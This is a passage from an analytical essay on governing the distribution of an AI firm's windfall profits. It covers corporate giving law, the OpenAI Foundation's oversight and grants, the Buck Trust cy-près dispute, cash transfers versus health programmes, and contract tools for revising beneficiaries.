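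A ban on political spending, like Anthropic's for its Public Benefit Fund, would not solve this problem by itself, because the grants that Bertrand and colleagues studied went to ordinary charities. The ban would allow a grant to a food bank in a committee chair's district. It would also allow grants to charities that managers favour because of their own ties. Fixing the beneficiaries works better, because a firm that cannot redirect its donations cannot offer them to a politician or threaten to withdraw them. The firm could still choose its beneficiaries at the start to please a government, for example by naming all Americans, but it could not bargain with the money afterwards.

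### Restricting the use or paying people directly

The 1998 American tobacco settlement shows how a windfall can be spent when its purpose isn't fixed in advance. The largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, which the states could spend as they wished. The states spent only a small part on preventing smoking and used much of the rest for other programmes and to fill gaps in their budgets.

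The negotiators of later opioid settlements tried to avoid repeating this. Under the agreements announced in 2021 with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, at least 85% of the money has to go towards dealing with the opioid crisis, including treatment and prevention. That stops a state from openly spending most of it on roads, but hospitals, sheriffs and treatment centres can still compete for it, and officials can use it to replace funding they would have provided anyway.

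The two cases are not a controlled comparison, since the second set of negotiators had learned from the first. Both resemble a Windfall Clause in that companies pay under a contract and somebody else spends the money. But the spenders were elected governments with budgets to balance, so the tobacco money is a better warning about naming a government as the beneficiary than about leaving the choice to managers.

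A more radical remedy is to keep the money out of officials' hands. In 2003 the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria distribute its oil revenue directly to its people. They blamed the country's poor economic performance mainly on waste and the damage oil had done to its institutions. If citizens received the money first, officials would have less to fight over and would have to justify taking some of it back in taxes. The economists expected serious practical difficulties but thought the result would still be much better than the existing system.

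Critics of direct payments object that people cannot individually buy roads, courts or vaccination campaigns, and that a government without oil revenue may be unable to tax its citizens enough to provide them. Direct payments also require the officials who benefit from the old system to approve the change and not undo it later. Governments have a mixed record of keeping promises about oil money. Alaska has paid dividends for decades, while Chad soon rewrote its spending rules.

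The objection about public services is weaker for a firm's donations, because the donations would be new money that no school or hospital yet relied on. A firm could also pay people equally without a government having to give up revenue. But a worldwide payment would be harder to carry out than one in Nigeria, because it would need a reliable list of everybody rather than of one country's citizens, including people in countries whose governments might invent names or demand a share. With the amount per person fixed, the list would be the obvious thing to fight over, as the population figures may have been in Brazil.

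## Who can hold the people spending the money to account

Whoever the money is for, someone has to choose the grants or send out the payments, and that person could steal it, favour friends or choose badly. Besides published reasons and outside review, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested safeguards such as requiring a second person to approve each payment and giving the people in charge a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks objected that duties and disclosure are better at preventing personal enrichment than at making the spending useful. For example, a manager who paid the windfall to a cousin's company would break a rule, but one who honestly picked a useless charity probably wouldn't.

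### Managers spending a company's money

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, so its courts largely determine how freely executives can give. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, Delaware companies may donate to charity as long as their managers act in the company's interest, and judges rarely question whether they did. Under the business judgment rule, a court accepts a decision if the managers had no personal stake in it, informed themselves adequately and rationally believed it would help the company, even if the only benefit is goodwill that nobody can measure.

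The gift must also be "reasonable". Courts take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. The best-known dispute involved Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental Petroleum. In 1989 the company told shareholders it planned to support a new Armand Hammer museum at its headquarters to house his art collection. According to PastPaperHero's *Sullivan v. Hammer*, construction would cost about $50 million and an annuity about $24 million after tax, and the museum would pay no rent for 30 years. Shareholders sued, alleging that the main purpose was to enhance Hammer's stature.

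The parties disagreed over whether the gift came to 7% of Occidental's net income or more than 15%. The Delaware Court of Chancery did not choose between the figures but still found the gift "within the range of reasonableness". According to Casebriefs' *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court also thought the shareholders had little chance of winning and expected Occidental to gain goodwill from the museum. Objectors including California's pension fund for public employees appealed and lost. In *Kahn v. Sullivan*, Holland (1991) explained for the Delaware Supreme Court that the appeal was about whether to approve a settlement, so neither court ruled on the gift after a full trial. That makes the case a weaker precedent than it looks. But O'Keefe and colleagues found only a handful of modern challenges to corporate gifts, and no American court had cancelled the gift in any of them.

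Courts are also lenient about gifts to executives' favourite charities. The business judgment rule would probably still protect a manager who only sits on the charity's board, because courts have not treated such managers as benefiting from the gift, but it would probably not protect one who works for the charity.

This law protects shareholders, which makes it a poor check on how managers spend a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to judge a Windfall Clause by its expected cost when the firm signs, and shareholders would have about three years from then to challenge it. Once the firm owes the money, its shareholders are about equally well off whether it goes to a children's hospital or to an art museum the chief executive favors. They could object, but they would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit. The people who would have gained from a better choice have a reason to object,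 but they have no obvious claim if the contract does not name them.

That leaves the board, which Larks expected to prevent gross abuse but not odd priorities. One of Larks's examples was a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, and PlayPumps, roundabouts that pump water as children play on them. Many aid workers consider PlayPumps a notorious failure. Choosing badly between the two could waste more money than most thefts, but a director who spotted the mistake would have no legal duty to correct it.

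### What executives have done with this freedom

Masulis and Reza (2014), in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, studied donations by American Fortune 500 companies between 1997 and 2006. They concluded that the donations advanced chief executives' interests and reduced the companies' value.

Several findings suggest that some corporate giving is a perk for executives. According to the published version of *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, companies gave more when the chief executive had personal ties to charities and less when corporate governance was stronger. The more a company gave, the less outside shareholders valued each dollar of its cash, presumably because they expected to receive less of it. After a 2003 tax reform made it more costly for executives to spend company money on themselves instead of paying it out, dividends rose, and cuts in giving funded part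 of the increase.

An earlier version of *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2012) found that share prices fell when companies announced gifts to charities with which their executives or directors had personal ties. It found no sign that boards cut chief executives' pay to offset the benefit. Chief executives also directed company donations to charities that independent directors favoured, which strengthened their ties to the people supposed to supervise them. New York Stock Exchange rules do little to prevent this. A director can lose independent status if the company does too much business with the director's employer, but donations to the director's charity do not count towards that limit, whatever their size.

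Not all of this applies to a Windfall Clause. The schedule would determine how much the firm gives, so managers could not donate more to please themselves. Masulis and Reza also measured harm to shareholders, and a charity may do excellent work even if the chief executive sits on its board. The finding about directors is more worrying, because an executive with $488 billion a year to give away could support every director's favourite cause with a small fraction of the money. The board might therefore supervise the giving least effectively when the sums were largest.

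### A foundation with a broad purpose

Giving the money to an independent foundation takes the choice away from the firm's executives, but the foundation's managers may answer to even fewer people. A charity has no shareholders, and the legal scholar Sugin notes that its beneficiaries and donors generally cannot sue over a breach of fiduciary duty. The state attorney general and the charity's own directors can.

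O'Keefe and colleagues point out that attorneys general have weak incentives to bring these cases. Attorneys general also answer to the voters of a single state, while almost everyone a global fund is meant to help lives elsewhere. A family in Malawi that lost a clinic because of a corrupt grant would have to rely on an official in Delaware or California to act.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest several internal checks for the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, the expert grant-maker they sketch. Several managers might have to approve each grant, or any manager could veto a suspicious one. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. The fund could also limit how much a single grant or country receives, so that someone who corrupted one manager could divert only a limited amount. These measures would make bribery harder, but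 they would not help much if all the managers shared a mistaken enthusiasm.

The researchers also borrow a proposal for outside monitoring from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. In his 1999 paper *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, he suggested that a charity or its founder hire independent agents to monitor the managers and sue them if necessary. The charity's charter would give these "contract plaintiffs" the right to sue, which beneficiaries lack. Manne expected competition for the work to keep the monitors honest, and thought the arrangement would avoid both frivolous lawsuits and attorneys general who choose their targets for political reasons.

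This suits a Windfall Clause because the signatory is already writing a contract and could make the monitor a condition of payment. The contract should also specify who appoints and pays the monitor, since a monitor the foundation's managers could dismiss would be of little use.

A monitor can only enforce what the charter requires. If the charter requires only that the money raise global welfare, a judge would struggle to rule that a concert hall does not count. But anyone with the accounts can check a requirement to spend at least half of the money in the poorest fifty countries. Every choice the founders make in advance gives the monitor something to enforce, which may be the best argument for fixing at least some of the shares even when experts choose the projects.

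Some evidence suggests that a donor's right to sue affects both giving and spending. *Valuing the Right to Sue* compared private foundations in states with different rules on whether donors could sue managers. Where they could, donors gave substantially more and foundations spent a smaller share of their budgets on administration. The effects were smaller and less certain for large charities that run their own programmes. Lower administrative costs do not prove that the grants were better. Under a Windfall Clause, the donor is also the winning firm, so giving it the right to sue would return some influence to the firm's managers, which is a reason to prefer an outside monitor.

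*Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* is more sceptical. It accepts that attorneys general provide little oversight, but finds no data to support the common assumption that charities hide a lot of wrongdoing. Without such data, it is hard to justify a burden on every charity. This is a good argument against new rules for food banks and local theatres, but a much weaker one against monitoring a single fund with hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because even a large team of auditors and lawyers would cost a negligible part of the fund's budget.

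### A trust with everyone as a beneficiary

Named beneficiaries have stronger rights because the trustee owes duties directly to them. Without having to persuade an attorney general to act, they can usually demand accounts, ask a court to make the trustee repay losses and seek the trustee's removal. O'Keefe and colleagues count these rights as an advantage of the Windfall Trust, their sketch of a trust in which every living person has an equal share.

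They left open whether the law would treat such a trust as charitable. If it did, the public might again have to depend on attorneys general, so the founders would need to include a right to sue in the trust's terms. That would also partly answer Larks's doubt about whether humanity could sue.

People may not sue even when they have a clear right to. If the trustees waste a tenth of a $488 billion payment, humanity loses $48.8 billion, but each person loses only $6.10 of a $61 share. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and each person would benefit anyway if someone else sued.

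Splitting the trust into 80,000 smaller ones, as O'Keefe once suggested to make it manageable, would not solve this problem. A trust for 100,000 people would receive $6.1 million a year, and wasting a tenth of that would cost its members $610,000. A lawsuit to recover that money might use up much of it, and someone would have to watch 80,000 sets of trustees. With separate trusts, though, beneficiaries could lose one trustee without everyone losing the whole fund. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several in different countries, with a way to stop paying any that a government seizes or corrupts.

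However, beneficiaries of equal cash payments may not need much skill to monitor the trustees. A person who expects $61 knows whether it has arrived and can ask the neighbours whether they got theirs. Journalists could use a published formula to check the amount against the firm's profits. These checks are much easier than judging whether a research grant was sensible, and the trustees have few decisions to get wrong. Monitoring gets harder as the trustees gain discretion. If they can invest part of the money for future generations, a missing payment might have been invested or stolen, and few beneficiaries could tell which. A contract plaintiff would be as useful in such a trust as in a foundation.

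### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest current example of a fund with a fixed purpose but no fixed recipients. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company in place of its claim to profits above a cap. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

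The OpenAI Foundation has since grown. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that valued the Foundation's interests at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million. The Times thought the $167 billion figure had almost certainly risen since the end of that year.

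The Foundation has promised and spent much smaller amounts. The table compares them with its wealth at the end of 2025.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Pledge for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| What a 5% payout rule would require each year | About $8.4 billion | 5% |
| Initial commitment, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |

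Most large American foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets every year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. This is a serious gap in accountability, because without a payout rule the Foundation could keep nearly all of its wealth in OpenAI shares indefinitely. Such a rule is easy to enforce, though it cannot ensure that the grants are good.

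The $25 billion was initially for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning technical ways of limiting the harm that AI does. Beaty (2026) noted in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the Foundation had given no time frame. The $1 billion pledge that Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* also covered jobs and community programmes. These are reasonable additions, but the Foundation could make them without anyone else's agreement, because its mission is broad enough to include almost anything connected with AI.

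#### Who supervises the Foundation

The Foundation's board controls the company, so in principle it could overrule OpenAI's managers. But in January 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sits on both. The overlap matters because a charity's directors are among the few people who can sue over its management, and most of the Foundation's directors would have to act against their colleagues on the company's board.

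The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, are especially important. They approved the reorganisation with conditions on oversight, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The settlement left the Foundation in charge of the company, with the power to appoint its directors, and clarified the size of the Foundation's stake. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two offices, and that the changes had made it better.

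The attorneys general had a lot of leverage during those talks because OpenAI wanted their approval. They will have less when they question whether an ordinary grant was wise. *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* recommends court approval for any settlement an attorney general negotiates with a charity, so a judge would at least review deals this important.

Critics want the Foundation to be more independent. More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed when the company was considering ending non-profit control. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asked whether the Foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation pointed to the 1990s, when California let non-profit health insurers become ordinary companies. The public's share of their value went to new, separately governed foundations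 that had no reason to protect the insurers. Critics also compare the Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large company too but has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year.

The Foundation replies that staying close to the company helps its mission. Taylor argued that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the shares will be worth and the more the Foundation can give away. Keeping control also lets the non-profit influence how OpenAI develops AI, which may affect humanity more than any grant. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Beaty quoted, said that whether the product serves humanity is as important as how the charity uses its money.

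If the OpenAI Foundation sold its shares and cut its ties to OpenAI, it could criticise the company freely but could no longer restrain it. While its wealth depends on OpenAI, however, it loses money whenever it does anything that lowers the company's value. This conflict could affect its AI resilience programme, which plans to fund independent testing of AI models and stronger industry standards. The programme's head, Wojciech Zaremba, is a co-founder of OpenAI. He no doubt understands the technology better than most grant-makers, but a tester looking for money might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about OpenAI's models.

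OpenAI has also made some critics wary. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas to several non-profits, including members of the coalition, demanding internal communications and looking for ties to Musk. Some of the non-profits saw this as intimidation. OpenAI set up a commission of non-profit leaders to advise it, but the advice was not binding, and the commission disbanded after delivering its report.

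#### What the Foundation has funded

In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 American non-profits. These grants made up most of its giving for the year, which was up from $7.6 million in 2024. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the $40.5 million embarrassingly small for an organisation with such resources. The recipients could spend the money as they liked. One of them, PICO California, belonged to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and received $450,000 with no unusual limits on advocacy. It planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more. This grant is weak evidence against the suspicion that the Foundation funds only groups friendly to it.

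A second round followed in October 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), 163 non-profits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. received $50 million for community services, arts and local journalism. They could choose any AI tools or none, so they did not have to become OpenAI's customers to receive the grants.

The Foundation may also have met its larger pledge. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million. The article is machine-written and gives no source for these figures, so they deserve little weight until the Foundation publishes its 2026 accounts. If they are right, the Foundation has increased its giving very quickly. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on diseases, had overseen just over $500 million of grants in his previous job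 at Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field. The difficulty of finding good uses for twice that amount in a year is a fair defence of the slow start, but a weaker defence of having no schedule at all.

Both rounds of community grants went to American organisations, although the Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity. This does not mean it has abandoned that mission, because the disease research could eventually help people everywhere. But someone in Kenya who thought the split unfair could not cite a rule that reserves a share for people outside the United States. Setting a fixed percentage for them would create that rule.

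### Anthropic's co-founders and their own money

Personal giving has even fewer checks, with better justification. Dario Amodei confirmed in an essay of 26 January 2026 that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). Fortune reported the same terms that month (Fortune, 2026) and again in June (Fortune, 2026). Forbes estimated in January that each co-founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which put the total pledge at about $21 billion. Lichtenberg calculated later in the year that each was worth $14 billion, which would raise the pledge to about $78 billion, nearly half of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth at the end of 2025.

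The pledge fixes the share each co-founder will give but lets them choose the causes, the timing and the method. It is a public promise rather than a contract, so a charity that hoped for some of the money could not sue for it. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth, is not legally binding either. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with the Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they make from selling their shares. Amodei's existing gifts to donor-advised funds are more secure than the co-founders' pledge because he cannot take the money back.

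Weak accountability is easier to accept here because the money belongs to the donors. If a co-founder spends it on an eccentric cause, no shareholder or named beneficiary loses anything of theirs. A single mistake is also less likely to affect all the money when seven people choose separately than when one executive directs a whole company's donations, although friends who founded a company together may share many views.

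Amodei's reason for giving makes the founders' remaining discretion more awkward. He warned in the essay of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge would leave the seven founders with much less to spend on themselves, which should reassure anyone worried mainly about luxury. But for now they would still choose who receives tens of billions of dollars, so the pledge does less to address worries about a few people's power over everyone else.

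## When a beneficiary fixed in advance becomes the wrong one

The best reason to leave anyone that much choice is that they will know more when the money arrives. A firm that signs a Windfall Clause today may wait decades for a windfall. By then AI may have put most people out of work, or it may have left them in work but made biological weapons much easier to build. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the donations to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the AI that earned the money, but nobody yet knows what the worst of that harm will be.

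### What a later choice is worth

Suppose a signatory is considering two causes, income for displaced workers and protection against pandemics. Each has an even chance of being the urgent one when the windfall comes. A dollar does 10 units of good in the urgent cause and 2 in the other. If the contract names one cause now, a dollar will do 6 units on average. Splitting the money equally guarantees 6. Someone who waits to see which cause is urgent, and then chooses faithfully, gets 10.

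But the later chooser may waste or divert some of the money. If a share *k* is lost, each dollar does 10(1 − *k*) units of good, which is more than 6 only if *k* is below 40%.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the cause named today turns out to be the urgent one, and let a dollar do *H* units of good in the urgent cause and *L* in the other. Choosing later is better as long as

*k* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *L*/*H*).

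The first factor is the chance that the early choice is wrong, and the second is the share of the money's value lost if it is. In the example they are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. Each other row in the table changes one feature of the example.

| Situation | Good per dollar if fixed now | Good per dollar if chosen later, before losses | Loss at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
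| Original example | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| Four causes, equally likely to be urgent | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| The later chooser picks the urgent cause four times in five | 6 | 8.4 | 29% |
| The less urgent cause does 8 units | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| The signatory is already 90% sure which cause will be urgent | 9.2 | 10 | 8% |

The case for waiting is strong when the future is very unclear and the causes differ greatly in value. If several causes would do nearly as well, even a little waste outweighs the benefit of a better choice.

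*k* has to include losses from poor priorities as well as theft. If an executive always funds a favourite cause that does 5 units of good per dollar instead of 10, the loss is 50%, even though the charity is honest. Research on corporate giving suggests that executives favour causes close to them, but it gives no estimate of *k*.

The example also supports choosing the beneficiary late, but it doesn't show that managers should make the choice. An independent panel choosing in the same year as the winning firm's executives could know just as much about the world. If the panel lost 10% of the money and the executives lost 30%, a dollar would do 9 units of good through the panel and 7 through the executives.

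Many donors already let someone else decide later how to use their money. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 financial year, and donors left about 95% of it for GiveWell to allocate. According to GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, it also made 18 grants that year, worth about $39 million, to improve its future funding decisions. A donor who loses faith in GiveWell can stop giving, but the people a windfall is meant to help have no such remedy, so they have more reason to worry about *k*.

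### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck's bequest shows how a sensible choice of beneficiary can become awkward when the gift grows. Buck, who died in 1975, lived in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, recounts that she made five wills between 1961 and 1973, all restricting her charitable foundation to Marin. The last one left the money for "care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. She chose the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that served Marin and four other counties, to distribute the income.

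The tax authorities valued the 69,156 Belridge Oil Company shares in the bequest at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, making the trust's holding worth $253 million, almost 22 times that valuation.

According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the trust then had roughly $30 million a year to spend in Marin County, which had 7% of the Bay Area's population. This was about as much as the county spent on mental health, social services and welfare, and three times what the Foundation gave to all its other counties combined. The money attracted people from all over the country, including an orchestra director from New York who wanted to move to Marin and did not know that it already had a symphony. A homeowners' association with a members-only pool received $20,000 to hire a swimming coach.

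The Foundation's own rules gave it a "variance power" to change the purpose of a gift without going to court. Using it required a unanimous vote of the committee that distributed the money. In January 1984 four members voted to lift the Marin restriction, two voted against and one abstained. The Foundation then asked a court to change the terms.

#### Why "more good elsewhere" was not enough

The request relied on cy-près, a rule that lets a court redirect a charitable gift if its original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable and the donor also had a more general wish to give to charity. The new purpose should be reasonably close to the old one.

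Buck's general wish to support charity was clear, because her will let a court choose other charities if her stated purposes could not be accomplished. Spending the money in Marin was plainly legal and possible, so the case depended on whether it was impracticable. The Foundation proposed to spend only in Marin for three more years, and then to spend an unspecified part of the income in the other counties it served. It argued that the size of the trust, Marin's wealth and the greater needs nearby made the restriction impracticable and inefficient.

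The foundation's director, Martin Paley, had written in January 1983 that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would continue to do so for at least five years. It would therefore have been difficult for the foundation to argue that Marin had run out of good uses for the money, and it did not make that argument.

The trial began in February 1986, and Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence comparing needs in other counties. The Foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so its staff testified about the shortcomings of grants they had previously praised. The charities that had received those grants were furious. On 28 July, the Foundation withdrew its request and asked to give up the trust.

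Some of the groups that wanted the money spent elsewhere had not joined the settlement, so Thompson still had to rule. On 15 August he refused to change the terms. He found that Buck had meant the money for Marin whatever its value, and that philanthropy could be inefficient without being impracticable. Nobody appealed. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, or nearly five months of its income, and the San Francisco Foundation laid off more than half its staff.

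The restriction was less harmful than it might sound. According to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*, it took over about $450 million in 1987, has since given away more than $1 billion in Marin, and still has more than $1 billion in the trust. Dale points out that the will required only that the money be spent in Marin, so people elsewhere could benefit. One of the three large projects the court later chose was a centre on ageing, whose discoveries could help anyone.

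#### What the law would do with a windfall

American reformers later added wastefulness as a fourth ground for cy-près, partly in response to the Buck case. Maine's *§413. Cy pres*, for example, covers a charitable purpose that has become "wasteful" as well as one that is unlawful, impracticable or impossible. According to an influential summary of American trust law, this ground applies only when the trust has far more money than its purpose needs, not merely when the money could be put to better use.

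CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts* reprints a case in which a trust did have too much money. Joseph How, a sea captain who died in 1870, left about $1,500 for "indigent seamen". A forgotten investment increased the fund to more than $300,000, and by the 1950s it had over $100,000 of income and too few poor sailors of How's kind to spend it on. Maine's highest court let the trustee also help the crews of fishing boats and oil tankers, but not lobster fishermen. The court relied mainly on a broad reading of "seamen", which was more open to interpretation than the words "Marin County" had been for Thompson.

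A fund for everyone alive could hardly have too much money in this sense, and it may not qualify for cy-près because a court may not consider it charitable. Charles Walker, a Texan who died in 2000, left land to start a fund that would give every American adult a million dollars, which he calculated would take about 346 years. A Texas appeals court held that the fund was not charitable, because it would enrich individuals regardless of need and would not necessarily benefit the community. As a private trust, it broke a rule against such trusts lasting indefinitely, and the court sent the case back to see whether a judge could rewrite it to comply. A signatory that wanted to pay everyone equally would need to plan for this problem, perhaps by paying only people in poverty, since relieving poverty is a recognised charitable purpose.

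A signatory would also find it harder than Buck's trustees did to argue that the gift was unexpectedly large, because a Windfall Clause is written for enormous sums. The legal scholar John Simon argued that foundations usually match the breadth of their work to the amount they have to spend, and that Buck might have wanted to do the same. A Clause could make this explicit, for example by sending the small payments due before a windfall to one country and the much larger ones after it to the whole world.

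### Cash or targeted programmes

O'Keefe and colleagues opposed spending the whole windfall on equal cash payments partly because GiveWell's estimates at the time favoured some health programmes.

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) estimates that GiveDirectly's main programme of cash for very poor people does three to four times as much good per dollar as GiveWell had previously estimated. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate part of their income, attributes the change to new estimates of how cash affects local economies, household consumption and child deaths. In Kenya, each dollar given to poor families increased local economic activity by $2.50 with very little inflation.

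GiveWell did not change its recommendations, because the programmes it funds are still at least twice as cost-effective as cash under the new estimate. Information is only worth waiting for if it might change the choice, so a signatory that had chosen health over cash in 2020 would have gained nothing by waiting for that estimate.

In 2025 GiveWell generally looked for grants at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the grants it made averaged about 16 times. If the benchmark is the old estimate for cash, as these figures suggest, then under the new estimate the average grant did roughly four to five times as much good per dollar as cash.

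Equal payments to everyone would compare even less well, because most of the money would go to people much richer than GiveDirectly's recipients. GiveWell values an increase in consumption relative to what a person already has, so an extra dollar counts ten times as much for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $10,000. Suppose a tenth of the world lived on $1,000 and everyone else on $10,000. A dollar divided equally would do 19% as much good as a dollar given to the poorest tenth, so a programme twice as good as cash for the poorest would be more than ten times as good as cash for everyone. Limiting the payments to poor people would avoid most of this loss and still leave little to anyone's judgement.

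Health programmes may lose their advantage at the scale of a windfall. The $488 billion a year in the 2020 proposal's example is more than 1,100 times the $427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025. Once every family at risk of malaria has enough nets, another net does very little. Poor people could usefully spend far more cash than anyone now gives them, but nobody knows how prices would respond to payments on that scale.

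#### The reply for cash

A health programme gives people what somebody else thinks they need, while cash lets them decide. Which is better also depends on how much a year of extra income matters compared with a child's life, and no experiment can settle that. GiveWell describes its own weights as "not an absolute truth" and acknowledges that some of the people it tries to help value income more highly than it does. It now plans to fund some programmes that would meet its usual standard only if income gains counted for twice as much as they do in its own weights. If they did, a health programme that GiveWell considers twice as good as cash would lose much of its advantage.

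There is also good evidence that recipients use cash well. *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, by Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, combined 50 randomised evaluations from 26 low- and middle-income countries. It found large average gains in consumption, food security and income per dollar transferred, and no evidence that cash discouraged work.

Cash also needs fewer decisions and is easier to check, so less of it should be lost. But if targeted programmes do twice as much good per dollar, they can lose up to half their money before a cash scheme that loses nothing does better. Low administrative costs alone are unlikely to make up that difference, so the case for cash depends more on the value of letting people choose and on how much money the best programmes can use well.

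The comparison may soon change again. With GiveWell's funding, GiveDirectly is running three pilots in 2026 that it hopes will do two to three times as much good per dollar as its main programme. In Malawi it gives shopkeepers and other small businesses $550 to $1,100 a month before local families receive their cash, so that they can stock up. In Uganda it pays about $644 to people in isolated villages shortly after a new footbridge connects them to markets. In Mozambique it looks for the very poorest villages and pays about $550 to every adult under 35 and every head of household. A contract requiring identical payments to everyone would rule out all three approaches, even if they succeeded, because each depends on choosing whom to pay and when.

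### Revising a promise without handing it to management

A contract can allow for new information in several ways. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019) surveys legal tools for agreements that people make before advanced AI and want to keep afterwards. O'Keefe calls an agreement stable if it preserves what its drafters intended, even if its literal terms no longer make sense.

If the drafters can list every possible outcome, they can write a term for each. For example, the money could go to displaced workers if employment falls below a certain level and to pandemic protection otherwise. In the two-cause example, a reliable test of this kind would achieve all 10 units of good without leaving the choice to anyone. But the drafters may leave out the outcome that occurs, or may not understand the future well enough to write sensible terms for it.

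O'Keefe proposes that the parties bind themselves now to some decisions that people will make later, within set limits. The paper covers agreements in general, so the uses in the table's last column are only illustrations.

| Tool | How it works | Possible use in a Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One side makes an offer it cannot withdraw, and the other decides later | The distributor may move up to half of the money from cash payments to a named health fund |
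| Impossibility doctrines | The law excuses a duty when a basic assumption of the agreement fails | Payments to an agency stop if the agency no longer exists |
| Contractual standard | Deliberately loose wording adapts to circumstances | Trustees must make their "best efforts" to reach the poorest people |
| Renegotiation | Certain events release the parties, who then agree on new terms | The parties reconsider the shares if most countries introduce a basic income |
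| Third-party resolution | An outsider makes a binding decision | A panel decides whether a named disease still needs funding |

The impossibility doctrines are as narrow as cy-près. In one example that O'Keefe quotes, a carrier agrees to take wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price. Fighting then closes the Suez Canal, which lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000, but the carrier still has to complete it without extra pay. A signatory could expect little help from these doctrines if funding its beneficiary had merely become a poor use of money.

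Loose standards save effort when people write the contract but cause uncertainty and lawsuits later. They also give power to whoever interprets them, so if the winning firm's executives interpret the standard, management effectively chooses the beneficiaries. Renegotiation is risky because the parties to a Windfall Clause are the signatory and the distributor, who could agree on new terms at the beneficiaries' expense.

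An outside panel avoids both problems if neither the firm nor the distributor controls it. O'Keefe discusses experts who settle technical questions, standing boards that handle disputes during a project, and arbitrators whose decisions resemble court judgments. Verstein, a legal scholar, calls the wider practice "ex tempore" contracting, in which the parties sign a largely incomplete agreement and have a third party fill in the terms while they carry it out.

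A panel's discretion depends on the question it has to answer. There is little room for favouritism in deciding whether malaria still kills a certain number of people, but a panel that decides what would do the most good has nearly as much freedom as a grant-maker and is just as attractive to lobbyists. As a middle course, the contract could name the causes and let the panel choose only among them. If the panel picked the urgent cause four times in five and lost 10% of the money, each dollar in the two-cause example would do about 7.6 units of good, compared with 6 for a cause fixed in advance.

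The voting rule matters too. The San Francisco Foundation needed unanimity to use its variance power, which protected Marin but let a single member block any change. A simple majority would have been enough to lift the restriction in 1984, though Dale thinks the decision would probably have ended up in court anyway.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside panel of this kind, an international body, to judge whether a global tax could replace the donation. Without it, a signatory could pay twice for the same purpose. If a signatory owed $488 billion and a new global tax took $300 billion of its profits for similar aims, the body might reduce the donation to $188 billion.

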